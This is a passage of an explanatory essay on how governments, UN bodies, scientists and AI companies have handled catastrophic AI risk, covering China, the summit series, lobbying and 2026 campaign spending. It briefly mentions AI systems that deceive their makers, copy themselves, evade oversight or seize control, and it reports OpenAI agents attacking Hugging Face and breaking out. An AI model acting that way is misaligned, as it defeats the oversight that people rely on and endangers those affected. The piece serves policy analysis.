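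Lower-ranking documents are more specific. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that providers of generative AI must check for, such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also includes a separate instruction to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. In an AI safety framework published that September, a national standards committee considered the possibility that a future system would acquire resources by itself and try to seize control from humans.

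China took up a broad idea of security that included catastrophic risk as one item. It had mentioned the risk and begun to assess it. In February 2025 it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions rather than a new laboratory, as a counterpart to the Western safety institutes. China's binding rules are mostly about content, but they require companies to submit many public chatbots to a security review before launch. Britain's institute has never had the power to require such a review. If Chinese officials wanted to test for loss of control, they could add the test to the existing review.

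China also has a foreign policy reason to talk about AI safety. According to Just Security, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China issued at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, is part of an effort to appear as the champion of multilateralism against American export controls. China's concern about AI safety may still be sincere, but the standards it writes for its own companies are stronger evidence of that concern than its international texts.

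### Scientists from both sides

Some senior Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risk for years. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua University, signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings of scientists that began near Oxford in October 2023.

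At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. They met again in Venice that September. The scientists warned that loss of control or malicious use could bring "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" and proposed that each country create an authority to respond to AI incidents, with an international body to follow (Fortune, 2024).

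These scientists come closer to one of Haas's epistemic communities than most groups in this history, because they had recognised expertise, a shared diagnosis and members on both sides of a rivalry. Yao also had standing with the leadership, and Xi wrote him an admiring letter in June 2024. But there is no public record of what Yao or Zhang told officials. The Beijing meeting took place four months before the plenum and may have influenced it, but official language on human control had appeared two and a half years before the meeting. The scientists probably helped to make that language more precise, and the 2024 safety framework includes several of their concerns.

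### From Seoul to New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. They dropped "Safety" from its title and added innovation and inclusivity to its aims, but the summit produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds and publish them before the next summit, but several missed that deadline.

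Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model evading human oversight through deception or copying itself without permission. China attended but didn't sign the agreement.

France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. The new American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order three weeks earlier. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

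India held the fourth summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its themes included skills, access to computing power and AI for farmers and patients. The companies made new commitments to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments required very little of them compared with the promise made in Seoul to abandon a dangerous model.

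| Summit text | Who endorsed it | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | Recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, without China, and the EU | Lists severe risks, including weapons and evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, without the United States or Britain | None; commends the earlier summits and promises work on risks to "information integrity" |
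| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and international organisations, including China, the United States and Britain | None; treats security mainly as a condition for trust and wider use |

China signed every text except the one with the most detail on loss of control. The United States signed again in New Delhi, once the text required almost nothing of its signatories. But Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

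Each summit's host chose its subject, and the hosts had different interests, so the series was poorly suited to catastrophic risk, a concern that few governments rank first. Sunak wanted a role that the EU had not taken, Macron wanted data centres, and Narendra Modi wanted Indians to share in the technology. Dean Ball, who had helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, found after the New Delhi summit that people in global policy circles thought it slightly impolite to discuss very powerful AI, because they saw "AGI" as an American imperial idea.

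Critics had wanted a broader discussion. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) examined the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the Bletchley summit. These efforts overlapped and had no single centre, but a few rich countries dominated them. Ulnicane found that they treated governance mostly as risk management and neglected what the technology was for. Hundreds of millions of people were using generative AI but had little say in the rules. Ulnicane calls this narrow, technocratic approach a "governance fix" and wants governments to involve the public.

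The New Delhi summit met part of that criticism, since far more countries took part and its main subject was the purpose of AI. It did little to reduce the power of large companies, which Ulnicane also wanted governments to do. As participation widened, catastrophic risk dropped off the agenda. That could mean the rich countries had imposed a minority concern on everyone else, or that governments without frontier developers saw little they could do about it.

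### The report and the network

Two products of the earlier summits survived the change of subject. One was the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley when governments asked Bengio to lead a scientific review modelled loosely on the work of the UN's climate panel. More than 70 experts contributed to the interim version of May 2024, including 32 nominated by participating governments and organisations, according to *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The experts covered bias, disinformation and economic disruption as well as loss of control. They recommended no policies, as governments had requested.

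That restraint is probably one reason the report lasted. Governments could support it without taking on any obligations, and China's nominee could work on it alongside America's. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, just before a summit whose hosts wanted to focus on other subjects. The second appeared in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

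The network of AI safety institutes, which governments agreed to form in Seoul, has also lasted. Its ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and later ran joint tests of models. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done, but they continued testing models.

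### The Security Council and the scientific panel

Britain also used its presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023, while Sunak was planning his summit, to call the Council's first meeting on AI. The secretary-general, António Guterres, told members that the technology's creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and he supported creating a UN agency for AI. Zeng Yi said that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments couldn't leave the technology to companies. Russia's delegate doubted that the subject belonged in the Council.

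Guterres then appointed an advisory body, which was more hesitant. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute complained in its *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* that the body's interim report gave existential risk little direct attention and mentioned it only with qualifications. The General Assembly's first resolutions on AI, an American one in March 2024 and a Chinese one that July, were mainly about helping poorer countries benefit from AI.

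The advisers did recommend two permanent institutions. Governments accepted both in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and settled the details in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts from every region, which Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair. The other is a yearly Global Dialogue among governments, companies and civil society.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026. The central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The experts argue that policymakers need evidence but may no longer be able to act on it by the time it is clear. Bengio went further in the press release, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious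 users (quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel also covered jobs, culture, child safety and human rights, so catastrophic risk was again one topic among several.

Five days later more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries met in Geneva for the first Dialogue. Before the meeting, Kawamori (2026) interviewed its co-chairs, ambassadors Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. Both spoke of an "AI divide" between countries. Tammsaar said developing countries worried that they might not be able to catch up, and López said some countries still struggled with internet connections. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found the same emphasis in the delegations' statements, whose shared theme was universal access to AI. The delegations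 disagreed on human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay put at the centre and the large bloc of developing countries did not mention. They said very little about which body should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

### What 1,534 submissions were about

Before the Dialogue, the UN invited written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The head of a French think tank that briefs officials on catastrophic AI risk searched all 1,534 submissions for terms such as "existential risk" and found them in under 1 per cent.

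The think tank's head is an advocate who admits to having "skin in this game" and used the figure to argue that funders should pay for more advocacy. The figure also came from a search for exact phrases. When a reader pointed out that about 7 per cent of submissions raised something like loss of control, the think tank's head checked the ones about AI pursuing goals of its own and judged that only around ten were about extinction or the permanent loss of human power. More than 200 submissions asked for "red lines" of some kind. The concern was therefore a little more common than the headline figure indicated, though still rare.

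It is harder to say why so few submissions mentioned extinction. The advocate blames self-censorship, and describes a joint submission from about ten groups that named no specific risk in case officials stopped reading. Most of those groups had publicly campaigned for red lines. Other contributors left extinction out because they disagreed. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, hoped the Dialogue would produce "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat and would treat AI as a product whose makers are liable for it. CCG, an Indian research centre, and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) asked the UN in a joint submission to look beyond nuclear and biological risks to cybersecurity, human rights and the conditions of the workers who label data.

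### A threat to a nation or to humanity

France called a UN Security Council meeting for 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It was the council's first meeting about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei told the members a badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He and Sam Altman asked for common testing standards and a system for reporting incidents.

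Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also wanted better reporting, but he drew a different conclusion from the attack on his own company. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions, and recommended more open-source AI. Hugging Face distributes open models, so he had a commercial reason to recommend them, just as Altman and Amodei had reasons to prefer standards their own firms could meet.

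The United States and China, the two governments that mattered most, disagreed. Kratsios had called existential risk an "ideological fixation" at another Council debate a year earlier, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. This time he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted shared rules and accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

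Within three days, though, Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but some experts thought such arrangements could stop a problem from escalating. The two governments used different names for the dialogue, which the White House called "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council called "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

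In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) help explain how both things could happen in one week. They examined 25 American texts and speeches, separating those that present AI as a danger to the nation from those that present it as a danger to humanity. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in its 2019 report. Military themes made up 10.7 per cent of the coded passages in that report, compared with 1.6 per cent in Biden's executive order. Scientists, by contrast, mostly wrote about humanity. The researchers count the International Dialogues among their American texts, which is odd because Chinese scientists helped write those statements. If anything, the Chinese scientists' involvement strengthens the finding that the scientists' framing crossed borders.

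Fear for the nation can make cooperation harder, because each side races to stay ahead and may consider attacking the other's data centres. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that it can also protect everyone. The United States gave up its biological weapons for its own security before it negotiated a treaty banning them. A government that stops its own companies' models from helping terrorists makes other countries safer, whether or not it intends to. The incident channel fits this pattern. Trump and Xi only had to prefer calling each other to guessing whether a rogue agent was an attack by the other side. They did not have to accept a global regulator or agree that humanity was in danger.

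### Did attention follow Downs's cycle?

Up to early 2026, the summits resemble Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle in their sequence but not in their cause. Alarm at Bletchley was followed by ambitious promises in Seoul and a loss of interest in Paris and New Delhi. Downs thought attention fades when the public realises what a solution would cost, but the public had never pressed for action on extinction, so fading public enthusiasm can't explain the change. Vance did argue that regulation would be too expensive, but he spoke for a government that had just taken office, and the hosts made the other changes of subject.

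Attention to AI in general grew, from five delegations raising it in the General Assembly's main debate in 2022 to 128 of 194 in 2026, according to a UN count cited by the Center on International Cooperation. Only attention to catastrophic risk rose and fell, and it rose again in September 2026, when Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. Downs's theory allows old problems to recapture interest from time to time, so this revival is consistent with it. But because the theory allows both decline and revival, it is little help in predicting either.

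Downs was more useful on institutions. He expected them to outlast the enthusiasm that created them, and the report and the network did. The UN's bodies differ because governments agreed to create them in 2024 but they began work only in 2026, after two summits had dropped catastrophic risk. The scientific panel was therefore already in place when OpenAI's agents broke out that July, and by September it had published a brief for governments on how the agents had done it.

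## Did the AI companies put the issue on the agenda?

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned governments about a technology their companies were selling, and many critics concluded that the warnings were good for business. Critics with opposing politics have made this accusation, including AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that wants companies held accountable for the harm their systems cause, and David Sacks, who wanted fewer rules when he was Trump's AI adviser.

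The argument that AI companies put catastrophic risk on government agendas usually combines three claims: that the companies invented the concern, that they amplified a concern other people already had, and that they influenced which remedies governments considered. Any of these could be true without the others.

### The tobacco comparison

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, gives the clearest short version of the argument that AI companies promoted the issue for their own benefit. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril recalls how American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, worried that scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril argues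 that AI executives do the reverse by announcing that their own product could wipe out civilisation, which even the nuclear industry never did, and concludes that they must gain from doing so.

AI companies might gain publicity by warning that AI could end the world, because the warning implies that their products are extraordinarily powerful. Bareis and colleagues argue that Silicon Valley figures have gained attention, political power and venture capital by making alarming claims.

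The AI companies might also gain protection from competitors. If the danger lies in a few enormous models, governments may decide that only licensed companies should build them. A start-up can't afford the lawyers and testers a license would require. Sacks made this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

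The most popular part of the argument is that officials who are worrying about superintelligence aren't working on biased hiring software or deepfakes. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp explain why this would suit a company. If AI stays controllable, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. Meanwhile the company can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for present harms. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously, but object to how much attention superintelligence gets.

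Bareis and colleagues go further and say that the extinction narrative is already creating political "lock-in". Their evidence is thin. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found that few considered the power of large technology companies, but they did not study how any government reached a decision. They also say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Andreessen has paid to defeat politicians who want to regulate AI.

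### Older than the companies

Kayser-Bril writes that until recently policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven risks, and that neither US documents from 2016 nor Commission documents from 2021 listed societal collapse among them. This is true of the AI Act as the Commission first proposed it, but the Obama White House's main report on AI, published in October 2016, described a future in which humans might be extinct.

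The idea of catastrophic AI risk is also older than every company accused of inventing it. DeepMind began in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites earlier work by Nick Bostrom on superintelligence (1998), Jason Matheny on human extinction (2007) and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI (2008). *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea back to the writer Vernor Vinge in 1993 and, before him, to I. J. Good.

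Some founders believed AI could be catastrophic before they had products to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and a month later he asked governments to regulate it. He therefore did not invent the extinction risk in 2023 to fend off the EU's AI Act.

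The founders still had a stake in the issue. OpenAI's founders argued that such a machine was probably coming, so careful people should build it first. This argument made the fear a reason to start a company and a way to recruit researchers who shared it.

Kayser-Bril finds it suspicious that no executive who signed the pause letter then paused. That is a fair point against Elon Musk, but Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei never signed the letter. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it. However, Kayser-Bril doesn't really believe in a plot, and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the subject worked and pushed ahead. The claim that executives amplified the issue is much easier to defend.

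### What the companies did with their access

Company heads amplified the concern in the spring of 2023. The clearest example is their joint statement with Rishi Sunak that May, which mentioned existential threats. They could tell a prime minister not only that a machine might become dangerous, as a scientist could, but also that they expected to succeed in building it.

Anthropic has since paid to keep attention on the subject. In July 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, bringing its total to $40 million. Anthropic described the donation as one way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

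The best figures on access come from Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior European Commission officials had 97 reported meetings on AI in 2023, as of November. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten of the industry meetings. The technology industry's lobbying budget had grown from €97 million to €113 million in two years.

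Corporate Europe Observatory thinks talk of existential risk helped companies get political access and appear virtuous by making promises about the distant future. But they hardly needed help with access, since industry already accounted for 56 per cent of meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament between 2019 and 2022, when almost nobody in Brussels was discussing extinction. OpenAI, as a newcomer, may have gained more from such talk, but Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, remembered its lobbyists demonstrating ChatGPT, promising that they were doing everything possible for safety, and asking for "flexibility".

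The count covers meetings on every aspect of AI, so it can't show what companies said in them. The few available records suggest that companies weren't trying to alarm officials. According to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to concentrate on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", the opposite of what a company would ask for if it wanted officials to fear the models themselves.

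This also counts against the idea that the warnings were advertising, though not decisively, because a company may well profit from telling the public that its future models might be very dangerous while telling regulators that its present one is harmless. But none of these critics has measured whether the warnings brought in customers or investors. Andreessen, who has invested heavily in AI, evidently sees no advantage in them. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he presents stagnation, fear and excessive regulation as the enemies of a good future in his 2023 manifesto.

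### Licences and the rules that passed

The suspicion that companies wanted rules to shut out competitors looked most plausible in May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate to require licences. Later that month, in Europe, he said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would leave the EU if it couldn't. He soon withdrew the threat. A company hoping to keep rivals out should have welcomed a strict law, because Mistral would have found it harder to comply with than OpenAI would.

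Large companies instead worked to weaken the act. *OpenAI Begged for AI Regulation and Then Lobbied to Water It Down* (2023), a summary of a TIME investigation by Today's General Counsel, reports that the text included several amendments OpenAI had proposed. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers in which Microsoft asked member states to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models not yet on the market. Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

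The rules that passed don't seem to protect large firms either. California's SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, and the top tier of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models applies to only a handful of companies. Congress never adopted the licensing that Altman proposed.

Anthropic is the best case for Sacks's suspicion, because it keeps asking for tougher rules. It wants governments to check companies' safety claims, fine them for unsafe practices and be able to block a model that could cause a catastrophe. Those rules would restrict Anthropic too. Some of its other requests would help it more directly by holding back its Chinese competitors. These include tighter limits on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. A company could make all these requests because it feared a catastrophe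 or because it wanted market share, so they are weak evidence of its motive.

The claim that companies shaped the remedies has the most evidence. Governments that took the danger seriously mostly chose measures acceptable to the companies: voluntary commitments in Washington, testing with the companies' consent in London, and limits that each company set for itself in Seoul. In Brussels, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models in the final negotiating session in December 2023.

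Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp's story about AI narrows the remedies people consider. They compare Andreessen's manifesto with a text from Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute, which wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems, and one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. With only one text from each camp, they can describe what each camp wanted but not how the texts influenced officials. Governments passed over the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's remedy, which is to halt AI development or control it strictly worldwide. That remedy follows more directly from a warning of extinction than voluntary testing does, and would cost the companies far more. Lobbying may not fully explain why governments passed it over, since ministers had their own reasons to avoid a halt, including economic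 growth and fear of China.

### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, argues that even a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves discussion. This answers the objection that the subject is a waste of time, but not that it takes time away from other subjects.

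Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years, or how much it would matter.

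The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. A dagger marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
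| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who had read about extinction thought AI somewhat more capable of causing it, by about 7 per cent of the scale's length in the first study. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they became slightly more worried. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in how much they thought immediate harms would matter, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Regardless of what they had read, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

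This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. It is much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can give two dangers high scores without having to choose between them, but a minister who assigns a team to bioweapons has fewer people left to work on discrimination. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas officials have had years of briefings and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

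Legislators' actions give mixed support to the critics' claim of distraction, though no experiment has tested it. Britain is the critics' best example, because its summit and its institute both left out the issue of bias. But British ministers had ruled out a general AI law before they took up catastrophic risk, so the summit didn't displace one. Congress outlawed fake intimate images but passed nothing on frontier models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

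### Money on both sides, 2025–2026

From August 2025, part of the industry paid to defeat politicians who wanted to regulate AI. It did so through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began with about $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, and that its position would mostly match that of Sacks, a critic of "AI doomers". *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors: Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together. The network wanted light regulation under a single national standard.

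A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Its campaigning arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave the group $40 million and barred it from using the money to influence elections, though a donation for public education can free other money for campaigning. Even a single company could be on both sides. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement, and its president was now funding the opponents of regulation.

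The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

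After that, much of Leading the Future's money went to safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains the same habit among cryptocurrency donors as a cheap way to reward friends and collect wins. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, but Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

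Counting wins could miss the main effect, which may be to deter legislators. White thinks much of the crypto lobby's power came from legislators' fear of it, and a member of Congress who saw what happened to Bores might avoid AI without facing an attack ad. But dozens of members demanded urgent action on AI that September, three months after Bores lost, so any fear did not keep them quiet.

In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had prepared for a fight over regulation, but many voters were angry about data centres. On election day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.
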